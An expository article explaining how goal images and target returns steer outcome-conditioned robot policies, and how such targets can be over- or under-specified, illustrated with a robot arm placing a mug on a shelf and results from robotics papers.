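# How goal images and target returns fail to specify the intended outcome

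## How a robot policy is told what outcome to produce

A robot policy is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in readings from a robot's cameras and joint sensors and outputs the robot's next movement. One network often has to handle many tasks, so the operator needs a way to specify the current task. Two common ways are a goal image, which is a picture of the scene as it should look when the task is done, and a target return, which is the total reward the robot should collect. Engineers can train a policy to respond to either kind of target using recordings of earlier robot behaviour. They train the network to predict the recorded action from the situation and the outcome that the recording later reached. A network trained this way is called an outcome-conditioned policy.

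Suppose a robot arm must move a red mug from a table to the shelf beside it, leaving the mug upright and the other objects on the table alone. One fixed camera films the scene. There are already recordings of the arm, some with people steering it by remote control and others with an older policy running it. Many end with the mug upright on the shelf. In the rest, the mug ends up on its side or never leaves the table.

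### Trajectories, rewards and returns

An observation $o_t$ is everything the policy receives at time step $t$, here one camera frame and the angles of the arm's joints. An action $a_t$ is the command the policy then sends to the motors. A trajectory is the whole sequence of alternating observations and actions in one attempt, $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T)$. The policy is a conditional probability distribution, $\pi(a \mid o)$. It gives every possible action a probability based on the observation, and the robot carries out one action drawn from this distribution. Many papers use $s$, for state, instead of $o$, but a state is a complete description of the situation, which a camera frame seldom provides.

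A reward $r_t$ is a number assigned to each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, $R(\tau) = \sum_t r_t$. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme that fits almost any robot task. Each step before the last has a reward of −1. The last step has a reward of 0 if the attempt succeeds and a large negative reward if it fails. A recording that gets the mug onto the shelf with 40 steps before the last has a return of −40, and a slower success with 90 has −90. If the reward for failure is −1,000, a failed attempt with 60 steps before the last has a return of −1,060. Somebody has to decide which attempts count as successes. In the mug example, a person watches each recording and marks it a success if the mug ends upright on the shelf.

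Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works with rewards, normally looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)]$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls this search "control". The learner usually finds the policy by trying actions and observing the rewards, which is slow on a real robot arm and can break objects.

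Offline learning uses only *offline data*, trajectories recorded before training began. *Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL* (2022) defines the setting as learning from a static dataset, with no interaction with the environment during training. If no recording shows the arm reaching around the bowl to get the mug, the learner cannot try it to see what would happen.

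### Hindsight relabelling

The recordings do not arrive with the labels that training needs. A person may have meant to stand the mug on the shelf and then fumbled it. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, start from the observation that such a trajectory is still a good demonstration of how to reach the state in which it actually ended. Hindsight relabelling makes use of this:

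1. Take one recorded trajectory, whatever its maker was trying to do.
2. Read off an outcome. For a goal-image policy this is the last camera frame, $g = o_T$. For a return-conditioned policy it is the total reward, $R$.
3. Attach that outcome to every step of the trajectory, as if it had been the target all along.
4. Show the network each observation together with the attached outcome, and adjust its weights so that the recorded action becomes more probable.
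5. Do the same for all the other trajectories.

The fumbled recording thus becomes a correct example of how to lay a red mug on its side. It can stay in the training data because the operator will never request the outcome it is labeled with.

Labels need not come from the very end. Ghosh and colleagues pair each step with every later state of the same trajectory and with the number of steps in between, so a trajectory of $T$ steps yields $T(T-1)/2$ training examples. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, put goals and rewards into one formula. With $\omega$ for the outcome and $f(\omega \mid \tau_{t:H})$ for the outcomes that occur in the rest of a trajectory, training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that solve

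$$\max_\theta \sum_{\tau} \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\omega \mid \tau_{t:H})} \big[ \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \omega) \big].$$

In their experiments, $\omega$ is either a randomly chosen future state or the average reward over the remaining steps. Which of the two works better depends on the task.

A network that fits its data well under this objective approximates one of two conditional probabilities:

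$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{observation},\ \text{final frame} = g)$$

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{observation},\ \text{return} = R)$$

With either a goal image or a target return, the probability of an action is based on how often it was taken in the recordings. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) defines the return version as the share of segments whose first action was $a$, among all recorded segments that start in this state, last a given number of steps and earn exactly the requested reward. Suppose that 30 segments start from the present view of the mug and earn −40 over 40 steps, and that in 24 of them the gripper first moved towards the handle. That movement then gets a probability of 0.8. Counting doesn't work with camera images because no two frames agree in every pixel, so a neural network replaces the table of counts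 and applies evidence from one recording to similar situations and targets. Nobody specifies what counts as similar, for instance whether a mug ten centimetres to the left is the same outcome.

### The Decision Transformer

The best-known return-conditioned policy comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. A transformer is the type of network behind large language models, and it predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. Chen and colleagues write a trajectory as such a sequence,

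$$\tau = (\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots, \hat R_T, s_T, a_T), \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

The quantity $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go, the total reward from step $t$ onwards. It replaces the plain reward because the action should depend on future reward. The network takes the last $K$ steps as input, which makes $3K$ items (a return-to-go, a state and an action for each step), and at the position of each state it predicts the action that followed. For continuous actions, such as joint movements, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. For discrete actions, such as video game button presses, it is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network assigns the recorded action a high probability. Either loss is averaged over the steps. Neither loss measures whether the predicted action would have earned more reward than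 the recorded one.

At run time there is no recording from which to compute a return-to-go, so the operator supplies the first one. The network proposes an action, the robot carries it out, and the program subtracts the reward just received from the target:

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t.$$

In a game with a target of 20 points, a move that earns 5 leaves a target of 15. The mug example has negative rewards, so the target rises towards zero. A target of −40 becomes −39 after one step and −38 after two, in effect counting down the steps left. Srivastava and colleagues use the same rule but had to cap the target, because penalties in the game LunarLander could push it above any return the agent could still achieve.

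Target returns do steer behaviour. On each of the games and simulated walking tasks where Chen and colleagues varied the requested return, the achieved return rose and fell with it, and on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker the two nearly matched. A target return also helps a network reproduce good behaviour that is rare in its training data. In a small grid world, the agent earns a reward at a door only if it picked up a key two rooms earlier. The training data were 1,000 trajectories of random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time. A network that imitated the data without a target return succeeded in 1.4% of attempts. The Decision Transformer, with success as its target, succeeded in 71.8%, and in 94.6% when trained on 10,000 trajectories.

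### Conditioning and maximising

It is tempting to read a high target return as an order to do as well as possible. The training objective contains no such order. Bayes' rule shows what the policy computes:

$$P(a \mid o, R) = \frac{P(a \mid o)\, P(R \mid o, a)}{P(R \mid o)}.$$

The first factor in the numerator is how often the recorded behaviour chose action $a$ in this situation, and the second is how often the return $R$ followed that action. An action absent from the recordings has a first factor of zero, so its probability is zero however high its return would have been. A maximiser ignores the first factor and chooses the action with the highest expected return.

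Suppose the successful mug recordings have returns between −120 and −40. With a target of −80, a conditioned policy works at a moderate pace, although its training data contain faster ways of doing the job. A maximiser would not choose the slower pace, and if it were free to experiment, it would also keep looking for something quicker than 40 steps. If a gentle toss landed the mug upright on the shelf often enough, it would settle on tossing. Srivastava and colleagues say that their method "does not formally maximize expected returns"; it learns to follow commands.

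As a rough check on this reading, conditioning can be compared with imitating only the best data. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of networks to copy only the top tenth of the data, ranked by return. Over eight simulated control datasets, these networks averaged 56.7 points on a scale where 100 is expert level, against 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. The scores differed much more where data were scarce. On the game Breakout, the Decision Transformer reached 267.5 and the network trained on the top tenth reached 28.5, apparently because the Decision Transformer could also learn from the poorer games.

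Ghosh and colleagues prove that, for goals, the policy that best imitates the relabelled data also has the highest possible probability of reaching the goal if two conditions hold. The same action in the same state must always have the same effect, and the recorded behaviour must have had some chance of taking every action. Each action the policy copies comes from a route that reached the goal, and repeating that route from the same state will reach it again. The argument fails for both goals and returns when effects are random, because a recording may have ended well by luck.

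In practice, people choose targets that make conditioning act more like maximising. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual method of setting the reward input to its maximum at run time. If the target exceeds anything in the data, the fraction of Srivastava and colleagues becomes zero over zero, so the recordings no longer define an answer and the behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates. Sometimes this works. On the game Seaquest, the Decision Transformer scored higher than the best recorded episode when given a target above that episode's score.

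### From upside-down reinforcement learning to current robots

The return version of the idea goes back to *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019). Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards from actions. Schmidhuber instead proposed a network that takes a desired reward and a time limit as input and outputs actions. The input could also include a desired final state. Srivastava and colleagues built the first working agents of this kind, and in the same month Ghosh and colleagues published the goal version under the name goal-conditioned supervised learning. These early systems collected new trajectories in rounds as they improved. Emmons and colleagues and the Decision Transformer used fixed datasets instead.

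In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) applied the goal version to real robot arms at Google DeepMind, using a transformer that receives a goal image where the Decision Transformer receives a return. They used each recording's own last frame as its goal and, for successful recordings, also used the last frame of a different success at the same task. In the mug example, a recording that ends with the mug at the left end of the shelf might be paired with a goal image showing the mug at the right end. Bousmalis and colleagues therefore describe the goal image as an example of the task being solved, not a specific state to reach, and they count an attempt as a success if the task is done, whatever else in the scene differs from the image.

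By 2025, one prominent line of robot work had replaced the raw return with a coarser label. Amin and colleagues, at Physical Intelligence, first train a separate network, the value function, to predict from the current observation how much return is still to come. An action's advantage is how much better things went after it than the network had predicted. If the network predicted 30 more steps for the mug, and ten steps later it predicts only 15, the robot has gained five steps and the advantage is +5. During training, the policy's input includes the text "Advantage: positive" for actions above a task-specific threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the others. At run time, the input says "positive". Each label describes a single action, whereas a return describes a whole trajectory. The robots also collect new attempts between training rounds, so the full method is not offline. It more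 than doubled the number of successes per hour on laundry folding and espresso making. *ExToken* (July 2026), a paper on fine-tuning robot models, nevertheless describes this procedure as a way to learn from suboptimal recordings by supervised learning alone.

The same work contains a dial between conditioning and maximising. With $I$ for the positive label and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the recorded behaviour, the robot can act according to

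$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)} \right)^{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is plain conditioning. With larger values, the features that distinguish good actions from ordinary ones appear more often in the policy's actions than in the good recordings. Amin and colleagues use $\beta = 1$ by default and warn that high values push the robot's actions to the edges of the recorded range and make its movements aggressive.

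Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) train *π0.7*, Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model, on demonstrations, failures and the output of earlier policies, and describe each recording in a prompt. Besides a written instruction, the prompt can contain subgoal images, the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label for mistakes. At run time they always request quality 5 and no mistakes. They also request the 15th percentile of recorded episode lengths, which is fast but well within the range of the data. A version trained without these labels did worse on every task in the comparison.

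The subgoal images are short-range hindsight goals. Three quarters of the real ones come from zero to four seconds later in the same recording, and the rest come from the end of the current subtask. When the robot runs with subgoal images, a second network generates them from the current camera view and the instruction, with new ones at least every four seconds. The operator no longer has to photograph a finished scene, and the second network fills in every detail that the instruction left open.

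## When a target asks for too much, too little or both

There are many ways the arm's next attempt at the mug task could go. The operator would accept some of these trajectories and reject the rest. The acceptable ones make up the *intended set*, $I$. The trajectories that satisfy the target make up the *matching set*, $C$. For a goal image, $C$ contains every trajectory whose last camera frame looks like the image. For a target return of −40, it contains every trajectory whose rewards add up to −40. A perfect target would make the two sets equal. A target can miss this in two ways:

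$$\text{over-specified: } I \not\subseteq C \qquad\qquad \text{under-specified: } C \not\subseteq I$$

Some acceptable trajectories fail to match an over-specified target, and some unacceptable trajectories match an under-specified one.

*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard test in which a robot must bring a room into a given state. The set of acceptable goal states, written $S^*$, is similar to the intended set. The robot never sees $S^*$, only a specification derived from it, such as a picture or a sentence. $S^*$ contains end states, but the mug task needs whole trajectories, because an arm that knocks the bowl over and then rights it can still finish in an acceptable state.

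Suppose the operator photographs a finished attempt. The mug stands upright at the left end of the shelf, the gripper is just letting go of it, and the bowl is near the edge of the table. Leaving the mug upright at the right end of the shelf would also be acceptable, but it wouldn't match the photograph. An attempt that stops with the mug in mid-air, just in front of the shelf, can produce almost the same frame even though it is unacceptable, because a single camera doesn't record depth. So the photograph is both over-specified and under-specified. The table compares it with three other targets for the same task.

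| Target | Acceptable attempt that fails to match | Unacceptable attempt that matches |
|---|---|---|
| "Mug upright on the shelf, nothing else disturbed" | none | none |
| The same, with exact coordinates for the mug | mug 5 cm further along the shelf | none |
| "Mug on the shelf" | none | mug on its side |
| The photograph | mug at the right end | mug held in front of the shelf |

Loosening the standard for what "looks like" the photograph does not fix the problem. Suppose a frame matches when its pixels differ from the photograph's by less than some total. Moving the mug to the other end of the shelf changes many pixels, and holding it slightly in front of the shelf changes few, so any threshold loose enough to accept the mug at the other end also accepts the mug held in front. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) tested pixel distance as a baseline in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor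 Learning and Planning* and noted that it cannot express which differences are irrelevant to the goal.

### Why one image leaves the relevant features open

A photograph contains no marks that separate what the operator cares about from what happened to be there. Suppose the scene has $k$ features that can vary separately, and that each one either matters or does not. A reading of the photograph is then a choice of the features that matter, and there are

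$$\underbrace{2 \times 2 \times \dots \times 2}_{k} = 2^k$$

such choices. Ten features are easy to find in the mug scene: the mug's place, its tilt, the direction of its handle, the bowl, a spoon, the posture of the arm, the tablecloth, the light, the view through a window and the exposure of the camera. They allow 1,024 readings. Each reading has its own matching set, from the tiny one in which all ten features must agree to the one that contains every trajectory because nothing matters. The photographed attempt is a success under all 1,024, since it agrees with itself on every feature.

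The true number is larger because this count treats each feature as either fixed or free. The operator wants the mug anywhere on the shelf, which is a range of positions. Other tasks depend on relations between objects. In one experiment by Xie and colleagues, the goal is to put a fork to the right of a plate, wherever the plate is.

A second photograph of a success narrows the possible readings, because only features on which the two photographs agree can still matter. If they differ in six of the ten features, $2^4 = 16$ readings remain. One of these is that no feature matters, and no number of successful examples can rule it out. That takes an example of failure or knowledge from elsewhere. Xie and colleagues get this knowledge by training a classifier on successes and failures from many earlier tasks, so that it learns which kinds of feature tend to matter. They then give it five images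 of success for a new task.

Another approach is to compress the goal before the policy receives it. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires the compressed goal to keep enough information for the best possible behaviour and to discard whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal. But the goal is still a particular state, and "irrelevant" means irrelevant to reaching that state. The compressed goal would therefore omit changes in the light but keep the mug's exact place on the shelf, because the arm can control it, even though the operator doesn't mind where on the shelf the mug stands.

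A policy trained by hindsight relabelling also has knowledge from its training data, and some evidence suggests that this rules out many of the sillier readings of a target. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) gave two existing robot policies goal images from various image generators and scored the images on 15 properties. On CALVIN, a simulated manipulation benchmark, the policies' success had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with whether the image showed the right object in the right final state, and about 0 with photorealism. The policies had apparently learned to disregard visual polish, but the paper also reports that unrequested changes, such as an extra object in the picture, misled them.

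### What decides between trajectories that match

The photograph fits both the mug on the shelf and the mug in mid-air, and the policy has to produce one or the other. In an idealised case, we can calculate how often it produces each.

Let $h_t$ be everything that the policy has observed and done up to step $t$. A perfectly fitted policy chooses each action with the frequency it had among matching recordings with the same history, $P(a_t \mid h_t, C)$. If the world is deterministic, so that chance plays no part, the start and the actions settle everything else. The probability that the policy produces a whole trajectory $\tau$ is therefore the product of its action probabilities, which the chain rule of probability reduces to a single term:

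$$\prod_t P(a_t \mid h_t, C) = P(\tau \mid h_0, C).$$

Running the policy amounts to drawing one of the matching recordings at random and replaying it. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, derives the corresponding fact for states. When a policy imitates only the recordings that met some success criterion, and the world is deterministic, it visits each state as often as those recordings did. Here the criterion is a match with the photograph. The chance of an acceptable outcome is then

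$$P(I \mid C) = \frac{P(I \cap C)}{P(C)}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 recordings from the same start, and 100 of them match the photograph. In 80 of these the mug is on the shelf, and in 20 the gripper is holding it in front of the shelf. The policy succeeds $80/100 = 80\%$ of the time. The other 900 recordings don't affect this figure, and 10,000 recordings in the same proportions would also give 80%.

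The success rate falls to 50% if we add 60 recordings of a different job, in which the arm holds the mug out for a person standing by the shelf. Their last frames also match the photograph, so only 80 of the 160 matching recordings are now acceptable. This happens even though the photograph is the same and the added recordings are good examples of their own job, because hindsight relabelling discards what each recording was for. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same pooling of recordings from different tasks. It shows that training first averages the behaviour recorded for all tasks, then reweights it by how often the requested outcome followed. The averaging can do more damage than the reweighting repairs. In the paper's example with two tasks, the resulting policies earn about 13% less reward than the policies that produced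 the data.

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) provides a rough test of the formula, with written instructions instead of images. LIBERO-Goal is a simulated suite of ten tasks in which the camera view doesn't show which task the operator wants. The paper's policy succeeded in 95.8% of attempts with the instruction and 9.2% without it. Without an instruction, every recording from the scene is a match. If each task supplies a tenth of the recordings, one match in ten is acceptable, and the formula predicts 10% success.

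### Where the calculation stops being exact

The 80% figure depends on a deterministic world and on a policy that draws its actions at random from the learned distribution, but many robots don't choose actions this way. Suppose the 80 good recordings approach the shelf from five directions, 16 from each, and the 20 bad ones all approach from a sixth. A robot that always takes the most probable action will then start with the bad movement and fail every time. A network trained on squared error instead outputs the average of the recorded movements. If the good recordings reach forward 30 cm and the bad ones 20 cm, it reaches 28 cm, which no recording did, and may leave the mug on the edge of the shelf.

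No real network fits perfectly. Russo bounds the effect of this. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the network's loss on the matching recordings exceeds the lowest possible loss. The network's probability of meeting the success criterion then differs from the ideal policy's by at most

$$\sqrt{M \Delta / 2},$$

where $M$ grows with the influence of luck and equals 1 in a deterministic world. In that case the same bound holds for the probability of an acceptable outcome, by Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two distributions can disagree about any event. With $\Delta = 0.02$ the gap is at most 0.1, so the real success rate lies between 70% and 90%. That is a demanding level of fit. $\Delta$ adds up over the whole trajectory, and over 100 steps it permits an average excess of just 0.0002 per step.

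Some errors in fitting a policy are systematic. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained on goals from further ahead in the recordings respond less to the goal they receive. It measures this response as the goal's share of the network's total sensitivity to its inputs. A policy that ignored the photograph entirely would draw from all 1,000 recordings, and its success rate would be $P(I)$, the share of acceptable attempts among them.

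Finally, if the target matches nothing in the data, the formula becomes zero over zero. This happens when the target return is higher than any in the recordings, or when the operator took the photograph in the evening and all the recordings are from the morning. Given the evening photograph, one network might respond to the mug's position and do the task, while another might respond to the dim light and copy the only recordings made under a cloudy sky. How the network generalises therefore determines which of the 1,024 readings it follows, and counting the data can't predict which.

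Over-specification does harm mostly by making matches rare or impossible. If a target is only over-specified, $C$ lies inside $I$, so $P(I \mid C) = 1$ and every match is acceptable. But each irrelevant condition shrinks $C$, so fewer recordings match and the network has less to learn from. Eventually, no attempt can match. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) gives an extreme case in which an agent in a scene with three red cats cannot reach a goal state that fixes the positions, colours and sizes of dogs and lions.

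### "Over-specified" and "underspecified" in robotics papers

Robotics papers describe goal images in seemingly contradictory ways. *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023), which steers robots with sketched paths, calls goal images "over-specified on the end state". *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024), which uses hand-drawn goals, also calls goal images over-specified, but says that an image of the final scene "could fully specify the intended goal". Batra and colleagues warn that a goal image "may be underspecified".

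Gu and colleagues are concerned with details that an image fixes unnecessarily, such as the pixels of the background, which is the case $I \not\subseteq C$. *Incorporating Task Progress Knowledge for Subgoal Generation in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes the same limitation, that a visual goal can represent only one specific configuration. Batra and colleagues are concerned with what an image leaves out. Objects outside the picture could be anywhere, and a picture is a poor way to ask for one object to be inside another. If the operator would reject some of those arrangements, then $C \not\subseteq I$. An image can easily have both faults, because they concern different facts about the scene. "Fully specify" is a fair description if it means only what the camera can see at the end.

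"Under-specified" also has a broader meaning when applied to language. Gu and colleagues call the instruction "pick can" under-specified because many end states would satisfy it, and Batra and colleagues say much the same of language in general. They mean that $C$ is large, which need not be a defect. An operator who is happy with any way of holding the can has given a target with $C = I$. Under the narrower definition used here, "pick can" is under-specified only if some way of picking up the can is unacceptable, such as crushing it.

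Gu and colleagues also distinguish targets that describe only the end state from targets that describe every state along the way, such as a full video. A goal image describes only the end state. However detailed it is, it doesn't constrain how that state is reached, so an attempt that spills the sugar and sweeps it out of view can still match.

### If every instruction is incomplete

One could object that being under-specified cannot be a fault, because practically every target is under-specified. Nobody lists everything they want, even when talking to other people. *Synthesizing Manipulation Sequences for Under-Specified Tasks using Unrolled Markov Random Fields* (2013) treats this as normal between people and robots. A robot told to pour has to work out which cup to pour into. It should also carry the mug to a table first, since pouring inside a cramped shelf is dangerous. A complete instruction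 would also have to rule out scratching the shelf, unplugging the fridge and an endless list of other actions.

The premise is correct, and it shows that the label alone is a poor guide to whether the robot will fail. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because $P(I \mid C)$ depends on which matching trajectories occur in the data. The photograph of the finished shelf is compatible with the arm having smashed a window behind the camera. No recording contains a smashed window, so a well-fitted policy won't smash one, and this gap in the target does no harm. The photograph is also compatible with a mug in mid-air. Twenty of the matching recordings end that way, and the policy fails one time in five. An incomplete target does harm when the data make an unacceptable match likely or, for targets unlike anything in the data, when the learner's generalisation makes one likely.

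Chen, Yang and colleagues removed the instruction, which left the policy with about as incomplete a target as possible. Success collapsed on LIBERO-Goal but rose slightly on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated suite of 50 two-armed tasks in which the camera view already reveals the task.

People fill gaps in instructions with what they know about the speaker's wishes, whereas an outcome-conditioned policy fills them with whatever was frequent in its recordings. This difference answers a stronger version of the objection, which is that people cope with incomplete instructions, so perhaps a competent robot should too, and the policy is to blame if it doesn't. The two ways of filling gaps agree when careful people made all the recordings while doing this task. They differ in the mixed data that hindsight relabelling was designed to use, where fumbles and recordings of other tasks count equally as evidence.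 With such data, a harmless gap can become harmful when the recordings change, as happened with the 60 recordings of the arm holding out the mug.

### How this differs from ambiguity about rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning has a well-known ambiguity that sounds similar. It tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, but usually several reward functions fit. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that Ng and Russell described this ambiguity in 2000, in the paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data.

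Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. So does potential shaping, which replaces a reward $R(s, a, s')$ for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ by

$$R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards count for less and $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero where the task ends. In the mug task, $\Phi$ could pay the arm for bringing the mug closer to the shelf and charge it for moving the mug away. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour cannot tell whether that payment exists.

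Reward learning infers an objective from behaviour. With a goal image or a target return, the operator supplies the target and the behaviour is left open. Two reward functions that recommend the same behaviour are equally good for someone who only wants the robot to act well in that environment, but two trajectories that match the same target can differ in ways that matter, such as whether the mug is on the shelf or in mid-air. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every compatible reward function leads to the same result in the intended use. The corresponding condition for targets is that every matching trajectory the policy might produce is acceptable.

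Solving the reward problem would not solve this one either. Even if the operator of a return-conditioned policy wrote the reward function and knows it exactly, a target return of −80 will still match every trajectory whose rewards add up to −80.

The 1,024 readings of the photograph are guesses about what the operator wanted, so they are closer to the problem in inverse reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues' classifier makes such a guess explicitly, while an outcome-conditioned policy makes none. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of how a person's behaviour relates to their wishes, and Skalse and Abate warn that a wrong model can lead to wrong conclusions about those wishes. An outcome-conditioned policy avoids this source of error because it has no such model, but it therefore cannot distinguish the 20 accidental recordings of a mug in mid-air from intended outcomes.

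## Goal images and the irrelevant details they contain

The photograph of the finished mug task over-specifies the goal partly because it also shows the bowl, the tablecloth and the daylight. A network could in principle learn to ignore everything except the mug, but hindsight relabelling provides little training signal for this, because it takes each goal image from the same trajectory as the actions being learned.

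### How training makes irrelevant details count

During training, the goal image is the last frame of the same recording that supplies the current view. The two frames may be only half a minute apart. The same lamp lights both, the same cloth covers the table, and any object that the arm left alone stands in the same place in each. Write $x$ for the part of the scene that the arm changes in a recording and $z$ for everything else. A training input is then a pair of frames:

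$$\text{current view } (x_t, z_t), \qquad \text{goal image } (x_T, z_T), \qquad \text{with } z_T \approx z_t.$$

The loss measures the policy's actions only on pairs like these, and two different rules score equally well on them. One rule is to find the mug in the goal image and bring the real mug to the same place. The other is to remove any difference between the two frames. Both rules produce the same movements as long as only the mug differs. If the operator reuses a photograph from last week, in which the bowl stood on the other side of the table, the second rule also moves the bowl.

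For objects, the recordings actually favour moving the bowl. Suppose the arm moved the bowl in 30 of the 1,000 recordings and nobody else touched it. In those 30, the bowl's place in the first frame differs from its place in the last. In the other 970 it is the same. So

$$P(\text{arm moves the bowl} \mid \text{bowl's place differs from the goal image}) = \frac{30}{30} = 1.$$

If some of the 30 recordings also put the mug on the shelf, a perfectly fitted policy will copy those and move both objects, because in the training data a bowl out of place was a sign that the arm was about to move it. The arm never changes the daylight, however, so the data contain hardly any pairs of frames with different daylight, and the policy's response to such a pair depends on how the network generalises.

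The difference between the frames is also a very useful cue, as long as the rest of the scene agrees. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, supply it to the policy directly. Their method adds goal images to existing robot policies that follow written instructions. An image encoder turns the goal image and the current view into features $F_g$ and $F_t$, and the policy receives

$$F_\Delta = F_g - F_t.$$

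On four simulated tasks, one base policy succeeded in 51.3% of attempts. Adding the goal image raised the success rate to 57.5% without the subtraction and 67.7% with it. The subtraction cancels whatever the goal image and the current view share, leaving the change the robot should make and every accidental difference. Fang and colleagues keep accidental differences rare by having an image editor produce the goal image from the robot's current view, so the lamp and the tablecloth should look the same in both.

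Even the training program can leave traces that a network may use to match the current view to the goal image. Engineers often crop and recolour training images at random to make a network more robust. If both images get the same crop and colour shift, the network can match them by those changes, which are missing when the goal image comes from somewhere else. When Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned their own policy, they altered the goal image separately from the current view to prevent this kind of matching.

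*Attacca* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole landscapes in the game Minecraft, where an agent receives a picture of a target such as a cow or a diamond. If the picture comes from the world in which the agent is playing, it also shows the surrounding terrain, and the agent can look for matching terrain instead of the cow. *Attacca* therefore takes each training goal from a different world, so that only the cow helps the agent. The researchers tested the agent with four goal images that had different backgrounds, for 50 episodes each. It succeeded in 68% to 96% of episodes, while a fine-tuned version of ROCKET-2, an earlier agent, succeeded in 8% to 28%. The two agents are different systems, so one cannot attribute the whole gap to the choice of goal images, but its size is consistent with an agent searching for matching terrain. Bousmalis and colleagues paired a successful recording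 with the last frame of another success, so their policy also received goal images that differed from its view in details the recorded arm had not changed.

### Photographs and sketches in cluttered scenes

In 2024, Sundaresan and colleagues compared goal images with sketches on a real robot. They trained two policies on about 80,000 recordings of people steering the robot through office and kitchen tasks. Both policies used the same modified version of RT-1, an earlier policy that follows written instructions, which they adapted to take a goal picture instead. One policy's goal was the last frame of the recording, and the other's was a drawing that a separate network made from that frame. They trained the drawing network partly on their own hand sketches of 500 final frames, which outlined the tabletop, the drawers and the relevant objects but left out the robot's arm.

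In the clutter test, the robot had to move one object near another in 15 different scenes. The researchers added five to nine distractors (objects irrelevant to the task) to the live scene, but neither the goal image nor the sketch showed them. The moved object's position was off by 7.95 pixels with goal images and 4.78 pixels with sketches, compared with 3.89 and 3.49 pixels without distractors. Clutter doubled the error for goal images and raised it by a little over a third for sketches. These figures come from the video frame that looked most like the goal, so they exclude any damage the robot did afterwards.

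The researchers counted such damage separately, as excessive retrying. The robot keeps grasping and placing objects to bring the scene closer to the goal, and may undo its own progress or knock things off the table. The results table gives the share of runs with excessive retrying, and each row covers 15 scenes.

| Task | Goal image | Sketch | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 33% | 6% | 0% |
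| Pick an object from a drawer | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| Open a drawer | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Close a drawer | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Knock an object over | 40% | 13% | 0% |
| Stand an object upright | 27% | 0% | 6% |
| Move one object near another, with distractors | 67% | 13% | not tested |
| Ambiguous instructions | not tested | 13% | 40% |

With distractors, the goal-image policy retried excessively in 10 runs and the sketch policy in 2. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time. The goal-image policy retried excessively in only 5 runs without distractors, but it is less certain that the distractors caused the increase.

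When instructions were ambiguous or unusually worded, the policy that followed them was less accurate than the one that followed sketches. The researchers tested this in 15 scenes, with requests such as moving an apple near "the orange" when there were several oranges, or "complete the rainbow". The position error was 8.03 pixels with instructions and 4.45 with sketches. Part of that gap comes from unfamiliar wording, since phrases such as "left apple" resolve the ambiguity for a person but were not part of RT-1's training. The goal-image policy was not tested on these scenes, so the results don't show whether a photograph would have worked as well as a sketch. It probably would have, because a photograph also shows which orange the operator means.

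The clutter test also didn't isolate the effect of using sketches instead of photographs. The sketch policy was trained on much more varied goals, a random mixture of line drawings, coloured drawings, edge maps and unaltered final frames. The drawings may also have helped for a reason largely unrelated to their simplicity. They leave out the arm and much of the background, so the current view in training regularly contained things that were missing from the goal and that the recorded demonstrations didn't remove. The goal-image policy was trained on almost no examples of such harmless differences between the current view and the goal.

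### Correction or confusion

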